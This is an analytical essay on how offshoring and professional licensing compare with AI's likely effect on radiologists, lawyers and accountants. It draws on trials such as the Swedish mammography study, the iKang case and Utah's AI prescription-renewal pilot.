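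Subspecialty training may also matter less for routine work. Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* reports that when Virtual Radiologic's readers interpreted common scans outside their subspecialty, their disagreement rates were no higher. These rates again depended on local radiologists voluntarily reporting disagreements.

Licensing can also leave patients without a doctor, and studies of the doctors who qualify don't measure that harm. According to research cited on the economics blog Conversable Economist, first-year places at American MD schools grew by 34% between 1980 and 2025, while the population over 64 grew by 140%.

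### The Swedish mammography trial

The nighthawk studies compared one radiologist's opinion with another's. A Swedish trial also counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the readers would have missed. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or with support from AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

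Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading work by 44%.

The trial provides much better evidence than any offshore firm had, but it supports only a modest change. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial cannot show what would happen without one. European programmes that use two readers could save a lot of labour by dropping one. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so a similar saving there would mean letting software read some of them unsupervised. In February 2025, Britain responded to the early evidence by announcing a larger trial,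 which will involve nearly 700,000 women.

### The chest X-rays that ChestLink can clear

ChestLink, software approved in Europe in 2022, handles some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A radiologist still reads any X-ray that looks abnormal to the software. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, said the software had made no clinically relevant errors in its pilots.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, with specialist chest radiologists setting the reference standard. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the original radiologists' reports identified 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, by the Canadian radiologist Khashayar Rafat Zand in Delve, gives the radiologists' rate for critical findings as 72% to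 93%, which seems to combine the two comparisons.

ChestLink did this well partly because it cleared so few X-rays. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 8% of the whole sample. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, including one critical one, so about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. The radiologists missed far more abnormalities, but the software would have saved them little work.

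ChestLink could probably clear a larger share of X-rays in a healthier population. Rafat Zand gives the example of the X-rays that Canada requires from visa applicants, and he argues that governments should start pilots without waiting for perfect data. EU device law leaves each country to organise and pay for its own health care, so European clearance does not settle whether a hospital may use the software this way.

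### Clearance and payment

Evidence clearly came before permission for LumineticsCore, software that detects diabetic eye disease. Its developer tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, against accuracy targets set in advance. It detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease. The FDA authorised it in 2018, and Medicare set a national price for such tests from 2022.

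Like Firm B's trial, this one tested a narrow task against a definite standard, and one body could act on the results. Software can get to market on its results, a route that had no equivalent for a radiologist trained in India. This supports the discontinuity view, but mainly for tasks narrow enough to test this way.

Medicare has been less willing to pay for AI in radiology. It began paying for it in 2018 and had denied about 53% of radiologists' AI claims by September 2025, or 53,857 claims worth $16 million, according to Radiology Business' *Policy* (2025). That implies only about 100,000 claims in seven years, a tiny share of the scans Medicare pays for. Some denials may reflect paperwork rather than doubts about the software. They are unlikely to have been meant to protect radiologists from competition, since radiologists filed the claims.

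Medicare paid extra for the older mammogram software before large studies found that it did not help. Radiology practices earned more by using it, so they had little reason to ask for proof that it worked.

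## Which tasks left, which stayed, and what happened to jobs

Even when foreign professionals produced good results, they were seldom allowed to do work reserved by law. But most professional jobs also include unreserved work, and some of that moved abroad. If AI takes the tasks that went abroad and stops where offshoring stopped, professionals can use the offshoring record to tell which parts of their jobs are safe. Whether AI will stop there depends on why the other tasks stayed. Some needed a person in the room, some were reserved by law, a few required skills that were rare abroad, and sometimes the client wanted a professional they knew.

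### Why tasks moved or stayed

| Task | Did it go abroad? | Why | Does the same reason hold back AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcription | Partly | No licence needed, easy to check | No |
| Routine tax returns | Yes | Clear rules, and an accountant still signed | No |
| Document review, contract drafting | Yes | A lawyer could check the work and answer for it | No |
| Three-dimensional image models | Nights and weekends | No licence needed, written protocols | No |
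| Diagnosis from scans | Very little | Law, insurers, wary buyers, scarce skill | All but the scarcity |
| Advice to clients | Very little | Trust, law, knowledge of the client | Partly |
| Court appearances | No | Presence and law | Yes |
| Procedures on the patient | No | Presence | Yes, without capable robots |
| Final approval | Very little | Law and payment rules | While the rules last |

Levy and Yu exclude interventional radiologists from their study because procedures such as guiding a catheter into an artery cannot be done from another country. Software that reads scans cannot perform these procedures either.

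Final approval, at the other extreme, stayed in the United States because of Medicare's payment rule, although an American-certified radiologist in Sydney had all the skill that a final read takes. This task will therefore stay protected from AI only as long as legislators and payers want it to.

Court appearances fall between the two. Even at a video hearing, a lawyer needs the court's permission to appear, which excludes both software and an advocate in Mumbai. Advice depends more on trust, and on knowing what the client has left unsaid. The American Bar Association added a professional rule in a 2024 opinion, telling lawyers not to rely on software alone to advise clients.

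The tasks that moved abroad have little protection from software, which could affect more of the work than offshoring did. Kshetri and Dholakia explain that transcription was easy to move because it took a lot of labour, workers could follow routine instructions, and clients could measure the quality. Yet estimates from the mid-2000s put the share of American transcription done abroad at only 4% to 10%. Hospitals and clinics sent nearly half of the work to outside companies, but many of those were American. Speech recognition could also replace the typists at these American companies.

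### Forecasts of how many jobs could move

In the best-known forecast, *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder (2007) rated 817 occupations from 0 to 100 for how easily they could be offshored, using the federal government's descriptions of each job. If the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, the job scored 25 or less, and he treated it as impossible to move. If the worker could be anywhere, even away from colleagues, it scored above 75. Scores for the rest depended on whether the whole workplace could move abroad, as a factory can.

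Blinder concluded that 22% to 29% of American jobs, or roughly 29 to 38 million, were or would become "potentially offshorable" within a decade or two. His offshorability scores were 95 for medical transcriptionists, 90 to 98 for drafters who prepare engineering and building plans, 72 for accountants, 68 for tax preparers, and 51 for paralegals and some lawyers. He treated the jobs of other lawyers and all doctors as impossible to offshore.

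These scores are based on judgement. A human resources professional who rated the occupations separately agreed with Blinder about whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases. The scores also don't account for licences, so an accountant scores high even though the law may require a local signature.

Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, tested the estimate with a telephone survey of 2,513 workers. They used the workers' own answers and the judgements of trained coders, and each of their preferred measures gave an offshorable share of close to 25% of jobs. The coders rated 6.5% of licensed jobs as offshorable, compared with 24.3% of unlicensed ones.

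Blinder and Krueger took this gap as evidence that licensing deters offshoring. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the coders judged a job by its duties, and their instructions mentioned things like face-to-face contact but not licences. Much of the gap probably arises because many licensed workers, such as nurses, have to be with the people they serve. The gap remained when Blinder and Krueger controlled for occupation and industry, but their occupational groups were so broad that nurses and programmers were in the same one.

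Another of their findings appears to conflict with Levy and Yu's theory that rule-based tasks are the ones that move. By the workers' own account, 18% of routine jobs could be done from elsewhere, compared with 32% of other jobs. But the survey defined routine work as "short, repetitive tasks", which describes a dishwasher's work better than a tax preparer's, so the finding probably has little bearing on the professions.

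A decade later, the economist Adam Ozimek checked what had happened to the jobs Blinder thought most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes the New York Times' account of the results. Ozimek had data on 26 "highly offshorable" occupations, of which 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk. Data entry declined, for example, but the number of actuaries rose. Together, the 26 occupations had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs.

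Ozimek found that workers in the threatened jobs had more often begun to work remotely, according to a passage quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2019). He was then chief economist at Upwork, a freelance hiring website that benefits if people think well of remote work. But Blinder largely accepted the result. He had expected the work to go abroad because the huge gap in wages would "push it to India rather than to South Dakota", he said in a remark reprinted by Governing, a magazine about state and local government.

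Blinder estimated how many jobs could move offshore and said that only a fraction would. Ozimek's result therefore shows that the estimate was a poor guide to job losses, not that it was wrong. Companies that wanted cheaper labour could often find it in a smaller American city, without dealing with foreign law or a ten-hour time difference. Software brings neither problem, so the obstacles that kept work in South Dakota will not protect it from AI.

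### Accountants, lawyers and radiologists since the forecasts

Employment in all three professions has grown since the mid-2000s. Blinder's data imply that there were about 1.05 million accountants and auditors in 2004, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 1.45 million in May 2025. For lawyers, LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* gives the number with active licences each year. *Radiologists*, from Arizona State University's career guide, puts radiologists' jobs at about 32,450 in 2025, up from the 27,000 radiologists Levy and Yu reported in 2006.

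| | Blinder's score | Earlier number | Number in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 72 for accountants | 1.05 million (2004) | 1.45 million | 38% |
| Lawyers | 51 for some, 25 or less for others | 1.14 million (2007) | 1.37 million | 20% |
| Radiologists | 25 or less | 27,000 (2006) | 32,450 | 20% |
| All American jobs | | 130 million (2004) | 155 million | 19% |

Accounting, the profession Blinder thought most exposed, grew fastest, at twice the rate of American employment as a whole. Its firms also sent routine tax returns to India in large numbers. Offshoring may still have slowed growth, since nobody knows how many accountants the firms would have hired without it. The count also includes people who are not certified public accountants, and it doesn't show whether the work changed.

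Accountants earned $94,750 on average in May 2025, about a third more than the average American worker. Lawyers' median pay was $159,670, up from $151,160 a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of lawyers rose 17% between 2007 and 2018 but only 2% between 2018 and 2025. Most of that slowdown came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so generative AI is unlikely to have started it.

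The figures for radiologists are rougher, because the two counts come from different sources. For their pay, Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologist pay, by workplace* gives a national mean of $359,820, while Works in Progress cites an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. The lower figure appears to come from the federal wage survey, which leaves out partners in unincorporated practices, often the best-paid radiologists. Both figures are well above the $275,000 to $300,000 that Levy and Yu gave for 2006, although inflation accounts for much of the increase.

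Offshoring did not visibly harm employment in these professions, which supports the supervision view's prediction about headcount. The evidence from radiology is weak because so few scans were read in India. Accounting is a better test, and it also supports the prediction.

### Why American radiologists are still in demand

In Works in Progress, the researcher Deena Mousa gives three reasons why a decade of accurate software has not reduced demand for radiologists. Models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers are reluctant to let them work alone, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's job.

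The first reason is the most likely to weaken. In 2025 most radiology models looked for one finding on one kind of scan, and about 60% of them were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of radiologists' work. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of programs to cover a day's scans. Mousa acknowledges that general models may handle more of the work, and by late 2026 some software was drafting whole reports.

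The second reason is about rules, and better software does not remove it.

For the third, Mousa cites a study of radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, who spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the article objected that the rest of their time included teaching, image-guided procedures and meals. Many radiologists neither teach nor do procedures, and the reader expected them to spend most of their working time on images. The objection seems right, especially for people who read images for remote companies, as they do little else. The radiologists most exposed to AI may therefore be those doing the work that the nighthawk companies created.

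Mousa also describes an earlier rise in productivity, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Results came back sooner, and doctors ordered more scans. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and according to Mousa, hospitals laid off no radiologists. If reading scans gets cheaper again, demand could absorb the gain, but only where someone is willing to order and pay for more scans.

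### A Chinese company that needed fewer radiologists

AI had the opposite result at iKang, a Chinese company that runs health check-ups. Gong, Li and Liu report in a University of Hong Kong case study that iKang cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year.

iKang has more than 150 branches, and each used to have two or three radiologists who read that branch's scans. In 2021 the company began testing software that first marks suspicious areas on each image, and by 2025 every branch was using it. A radiologist still reads the whole scan and makes the final judgement, but iKang estimates that reading takes about half as long with the software. The company then moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres. A scan taken in Yinchuan, a smaller city, can now go to specialists in Xi'an.

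Halving the reading time would by itself have let 200 radiologists do the work of 400. The other 40 jobs probably disappeared because pooling evens out the workload between busy and quiet branches, as the nighthawk companies had found, and because iKang pays bonuses for extra reading. Each remaining radiologist reads about 50,000 images a year, up from 20,000.

iKang reported that quality also improved. The software did about as well as the most senior radiologists, and the two together missed less. Customer complaints, already few, fell by about half. Most of these figures are the company's own, and the case study does not follow the 240 radiologists who lost their positions.

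CT reading in Vancouver and image reading at iKang sped up by about the same factor, but jobs disappeared only at iKang. Licensing explains little of this difference, because a qualified radiologist reads every scan in both places. Local rules in China saved a few jobs by requiring some branches to keep a radiologist on site. State-by-state licensing makes pooling scans more expensive in the United States, but companies such as vRad still pool them across the country.

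Payment is a better explanation. More than 60% of iKang's customers come through employers who buy annual check-ups for their staff, so the number of scans depends on how many employees there are, not on how fast scans are read. iKang keeps the savings from faster reading. American hospitals and practices usually earn more by doing more scans, and many American radiologists are partners in their practice, so they share in the gain and are unlikely to cut their own jobs. The shortage also mattered, because a practice with vacancies can use the time software saves to leave them unfilled.

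The cases differ too, because people at a company check-up are mostly healthy and mainly get chest images and other routine scans, for which developers have plenty of training data. A radiologist in an American hospital also reads scans of patients with injuries or cancers under treatment, and discusses cases with other doctors. Gong and colleagues note that the Mayo Clinic, which treats many such patients, increased its radiology staff by 55% over a decade.

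The closest American equivalent to iKang's work is probably breast screening, because the number of women due for a mammogram sets the volume. AI sharply reduced the reading work in the Swedish trial. If American radiology loses jobs while radiologists still sign the reports, the losses are likely to start in screening.

The iKang case is also stronger evidence against the supervision view than any failure of licensing would be, because 60% of the jobs disappeared even though the profession kept its final say over every scan.

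### The cases that juniors learn on

During the offshoring years, some observers expected the simple cases in professional work to go abroad and the hard ones to stay. Singapore's X-ray pilot was a small example.

The British radiologist who worried about spine scans had warned Levy and Yu that this split would harm training, and a senior radiologist in Singapore raised the same point. Trainees would also have fewer ordinary scans to compare with the difficult ones. Each hospital that sent its simple scans away would save time or money, but the country would later have too few people able to read the hard ones.

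An engineer at Motorola had made a similar point about software to one of the two researchers. Every software architect starts as a programmer, he said, so a country that sends its programming abroad will eventually find the architects there too. A country can give up bricklaying and keep its architects, because bricklayers do not become architects. Radiology resembles software in this respect. Levy and Yu found that the Indian firms were already trying to keep their staff by giving them harder work.

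Offshoring never properly tested the objection, because Singapore sent too few X-rays abroad and British hospitals mostly used companies whose radiologists were in Britain. Britain is now very short of radiologists, but nothing suggests that sending out simple scans caused the shortage.

AI could test it on a much larger scale, and iKang gives some early evidence. The company chose which radiologists to keep partly by ability, error rate and experience, and those who stayed were generally more experienced. They had learned in the old branches, on the routine scans that software now reads first. iKang can replace them for some years by hiring from hospitals that still train beginners, but if the hospitals reorganised in the same way, there would be fewer places to hire from.

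There is no sign yet that US radiology is training fewer people. Residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. But hospitals decide how many trainees to take years before those trainees qualify, so the number reflects hospitals' expectations more than any effect AI has had so far.

Law is more exposed, because junior lawyers and paralegals had done the document review and research that went to India. Legal employment has nonetheless held up. *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* (Mehta, 2026) reports that American legal services employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, some 20,800 more than a year earlier. Of the students who finished law school in 2024, 93.4% had a job within ten months, a record according to LawFuel. Large firms often choose new associates a year or more before they graduate, so many of those offers date from before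 the latest AI systems. The employment figure also combines partners, associates and secretaries, so it would not show whether firms were hiring fewer beginners and more experienced lawyers.

The reassuring official forecasts deserve little weight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of jobs for lawyers to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034. Two decades earlier, it had expected demand for medical transcriptionists to grow by 51% by 2008, just as the work was starting to move to India and then to software.

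The wider market for office work is weaker. A group of industries that includes banking, software, consulting, accounting and legal services added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, but lost an average of 191,000 a year over the three years to early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Gad Levanon, an economist who studied these industries, thinks they are unusually exposed to automation, though companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Since legal services were still growing, the losses must have come mostly from the other industries, where few workers need a licence. This partly supports Baldwin's expectation that licensed workers would be better placed than other office staff to resist.

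Accounting is the hardest of the three professions to interpret. Before its firms began using generative AI, they were already sending simple tax returns abroad, and fewer students were entering the profession. If firms now hire fewer juniors, it will be difficult to tell whether they need fewer or cannot find them. A fall in starting pay would suggest that they need fewer, because firms competing for scarce graduates would have to offer more.

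## Whether software may serve clients without a licensed professional

At iKang, a radiologist still made the final judgement on every scan. When a patient or client goes straight to software, no licensed professional is involved, so the conditions a profession sets for its members' use of AI do not apply. The supervision view predicts that such direct use will stay rare for reserved tasks, while the discontinuity view predicts that it will become common.

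### Why offshore firms rarely sold to the public

Offshore providers almost never sold reserved services directly to clients in rich countries. They sold to radiology practices, accounting firms, law firms and corporate legal departments, which all had a licensed person to sign or use the work. The limited use a direct customer could make of the work probably mattered more than unauthorised-practice laws, which an American state would have struggled to enforce against a firm in Mumbai. American hospitals would not treat a patient on an unlicensed radiologist's report, insurers would not pay for it, and courts would not hear an Indian advocate. Clients who wanted only advice could use it without anyone's approval, but they had no good way to judge the adviser and nobody in their own country to sue.

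The main exception was the sale of prescription drugs. From the late 1990s, websites in America and abroad sold medicines to Americans, often after the customer had filled in a questionnaire. Customers paid for the drugs themselves and could take them without anyone's signature. Congress responded in 2008 with the Ryan Haight Act, named after a Californian teenager who died after taking painkillers he had bought online. The act generally requires a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs over the internet. People bypassed the profession when they could use what they bought without anyone else having to accept it, and they can use most of what they ask a chatbot for in the same way.

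### Utah's prescription pilot

A prescription renewal is a harder case, because the pharmacist must accept it. A renewal is a new authorisation, which pharmacists generally cannot give, whereas a refill is a further supply under an existing prescription. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that patients who cannot easily see a doctor may struggle to get a renewal. Doctors who renew prescriptions by email are not paid for it.

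Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules for companies in any industry. The office signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. A patient pays $4, and Doctronic's software asks about the medicine, side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The list of drugs eligible for renewal began with 192, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and one has since been removed.

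Reports conflict on whether a doctor is involved when Utah's chatbot renews prescriptions. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, wrote in July that the state had let the chatbot renew them "without a doctor". The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives a different account, which describes three phases. Healthesystems gives the number of patients in the first two.

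| Phase | Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Reviews every renewal soon after the software issues it |
| Three | Later patients | Checks a random sample |

Other accounts of the later phases differ from the state's letter. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% of the rest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sample in phase two. The letter is the better authority, since the state decides when the pilot moves to its next phase.

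Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that Utah's pilot was still in phase one on 4 November 2026, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. It had not yet operated autonomously, although it is often described as the first autonomous AI in American medicine. Constantin's phrase describes what the agreement would allow later.

The pilot's contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), runs for 12 months from signing and so would have ended in October. The pilot was still operating in November, so the state must have extended the contract or counted the 12 months from the launch.

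Doctronic's patients do bypass their own doctors, though, because the doctors who approve the renewals work for Doctronic. The $4 fee also gives the company a reason to want the later phases. If a doctor costs $150 an hour (an assumed figure), the fee pays for 96 seconds of review and leaves nothing for the software.

### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommendations agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, on the others. A second doctor then looked at those cases, and in about two of them neither doctor thought a renewal appropriate. The doctors judged that about nine of the 28 requests passed to them did not need to be.

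Before the pilot produced these results, the state had cited company data showing that the software matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The first reviewer's agreement rate was lower, at 91%, but doctors also disagree with each other. In slides published as the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office told the medical board that its reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another.

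A weakness of these figures is that the reviewing doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered. They could ask for more, but had no separate examination to compare it with. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Newsweek that a patient's lab values might be high enough to justify changing or stopping a drug. If the software never asks for a recent test, a reviewer might not notice that one is missing. Doctronic also used its own reviewers, and the state has since begun an independent review.

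According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have good evidence that the pilot helped patients.

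The planned phases are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were seriously harmed, it could still be as high as about 0.25%. That may be too high for a routine renewal, and after those two phases the software would start issuing prescriptions that no doctor sees.

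### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical board learned of the agreement only after the service had opened. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and interactions. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

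The state refused the board's request the next day. The directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that the service met the standard of care because a doctor already reviewed every decision. They reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity" and complained in a footnote that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

The state's answer is good for phase one but does not address phase three, which was the board's real worry. The board's argument also has a weakness, because it described how a careful doctor renews a prescription, while some doctors answering email requests at the end of the day probably approve them after a glance. The software asks its questions every time. A fair trial would compare the software with renewals as doctors actually do them, but the published results only compare it with doctors reviewing its work.

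The two sides have since moved closer. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on 18 June one member, James Sutton, complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". But the board and the office later set up a joint working group, Fierce Healthcare reports, and the office asked the board to help it evaluate about 40 new proposals for health pilots. The office's ideas for permanent rules include putting AI under doctors' supervision and licensing it somewhat like a doctor, after a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

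Doctors in Utah can therefore give their views but cannot veto decisions. Singapore's radiologists were in much the same position in 2005. Utah is also waiving licensing rules for some dental diagnoses and a youth therapy programme that some schools are testing, according to Axios.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, wrote to the board in June objecting to renewals without a doctor's prior approval. In July Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, and ten others asked medical boards to oppose AI renewals. They warned that some AI vendors protect themselves by contract while patients struggle to get the records that would show what went wrong. Mello, who sits on the state's advisory group for health AI, thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis". But she found its contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries,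 according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes its tool after approval without the same scrutiny. The state has since listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot.

### What the medical boards now recommend

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license American doctors, had prepared for AI that assists a doctor. Its 2024 policy emphasised human accountability and held that AI should generally not replace human judgement (FSMB, 2024). In May 2026 the FSMB formed a working group on regulating AI, partly because states were proposing and setting up trials like Utah's (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). At the Utah meeting in June, an FSMB staff member said the organisation had no guidance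 for autonomous use.

In December the federation called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services itself, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. It wants physician-level standards for such tools (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). A standard would be pointless if no software could ever meet it, so the federation seems to be moving from simply refusing autonomous AI to setting conditions for it. The AMA similarly accepted in October that software could earn authority for a defined task.

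The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them, and a board may not have the power to enforce them. In Utah the board can only advise. The Cicero bill would keep medical boards from restricting licensed AI services in any state that passed it.

### Therapy bans and professional titles

Several states, by contrast, do not let software provide therapy on its own. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Illinois law, signed in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and some other support, but the software may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with a client. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

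These bans are narrower than they sound. The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. Nevada's law, also from 2025, covers software specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and companies that claim their AI can provide such care. A general chatbot that someone talks to about a divorce probably falls outside both laws. A company could therefore be unable to offer a carefully tested therapy program in those states, while an untested general chatbot remains available.

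The bans are hard to reconcile with the shortage view. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government counts as short of mental health professionals, so that view predicts that states would be most likely to loosen the rules for therapy. Legislators were probably reacting to reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves. A shortage makes people more willing to accept an unproven provider, but publicised deaths make them less willing.

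Title laws are milder, and work like certification rather than licensing. In 2025 Oregon barred AI from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse", but an app there can still answer the questions that a nurse would answer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars companies from using terms that imply their AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional, and lets the licensing boards enforce this.

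### Federal bills

Federal law requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to authorise a prescription drug. Utah can waive its own rules but not this requirement, which phase three might test. The state could argue that it has the authority to decide who is licensed. The Healthy Technology Act, the 2025 bill on AI prescribing, would settle the question by letting AI qualify as a practitioner. Its sponsor, Representative David Schweikert, introduced an earlier version in 2023 that never left committee.

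A Senate bill from October 2025, the GUARD Act, would instead require chatbots to tell users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, has started a programme to build AI agents that manage heart disease. The programme is closer to the shortage view, since the government is paying to develop the capacity before settling the rules for using it.

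### Law

Unauthorised-practice rules for lawyers are broader in most American states than in England, because they usually cover legal advice as well as court work. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that prepared wills and leases from the customer's answers, under the state's rules. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. Texas thus regulated what the software's makers said about it, as Oregon later did for nursing.

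The next well-known case also concerned advertising. DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". An Illinois law firm sued it for practising without a licence, but a judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm could not show that it had been harmed. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the commission finalised an order that required the company to pay $193,000 and stop advertising its service as equal to a human lawyer without evidence.

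In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for, among other things, practising law without a licence. The insurer alleged that ChatGPT had helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that the insurer had to pay lawyers to answer her many filings. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit. Unauthorised-practice rules are supposed to protect clients, but this suit came from the woman's opponent, and she had herself chosen the chatbot over her lawyer. A court that accepted the unlicensed-practice claim would have to say where general information ends and legal advice begins, which is difficult when a user can keep asking more specific questions.

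In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began a trial that let companies with non-lawyer owners into the legal market, along with some services not delivered by lawyers. Arizona began licensing firms with non-lawyer owners in 2021. Arizona's change makes it easier for a technology company to own a law firm, but each firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, and lawyers still practise the law.

England has gone furthest in approving a firm built around software. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide regulated legal services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, with services ranging from a £2 reminder letter to trial documents. The client must approve each step, and the software may not propose case law, where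 it could invent citations. Named solicitors remain accountable, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, a lawyer and co-founder of the firm, said he would check every document at first and later check only a sample, much like the phases of Utah's pilot.

Garfield.Law is a licensed firm supervised by a solicitor, so it fits the supervision view even though clients deal mainly with software. English law also leaves more room for unlicensed competitors because it reserves only six kinds of legal work for authorised providers, including conducting litigation and speaking in court. General legal advice is not reserved, so a chatbot can lawfully advise an English tenant about a lease. Garfield.Law needed authorisation because it conducts litigation.

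### Accounting and engineering

Accounting boards do not appear to have let software sign anything that the law reserves for accountants. In most American states, however, preparing a tax return is not reserved, so taxpayers have for decades bought tax software and filed the results themselves. Anyone with an IRS identification number can also prepare returns for a fee, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the IRS had no authority to license these preparers. The reserved work is mainly the audit opinion on a company's accounts, which investors and lenders want from an independent person they can sue.

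Engineering boards have not created an equivalent of Utah's pilot either. A property owner can ask a chatbot to design a retaining wall, but a building department that requires an engineer's seal for the wall will not issue a permit without one. Utah's AI office could consider an engineering company's application, since the office's powers cover every industry.

### Sorting the new laws

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, according to the law and consulting firm Manatt Health. By the end of July, governors in 22 states had signed 33 into law. The table sorts a sample of 17 measures: the seven therapy bans listed by Ruder, the California and Oregon title laws, and two groups of four from other lists. *News & Notes* (2025), a column in the Journal of Medical Regulation, lists four states that bar insurers from letting AI alone deny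 coverage. Sherman (2026), in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, lists four that have set up trial programs for health AI.

| What the law does | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits AI therapy | Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont | 7 |
| Prohibits AI from using professional titles | California, Oregon | 2 |
| Requires a person to make the decision | Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas | 4 |
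| Waives rules for a trial | Delaware, Kansas, Texas, Utah | 4 |
| Licenses software permanently | None | 0 |

The sample is not representative. It leaves out laws that only require companies to disclose their use of AI, and Utah's trial scheme dates from 2024. But it shows that the states are far from licensing software. Even the four most permissive states offer only temporary waivers. Seven more were considering similar schemes in June, according to Sherman.

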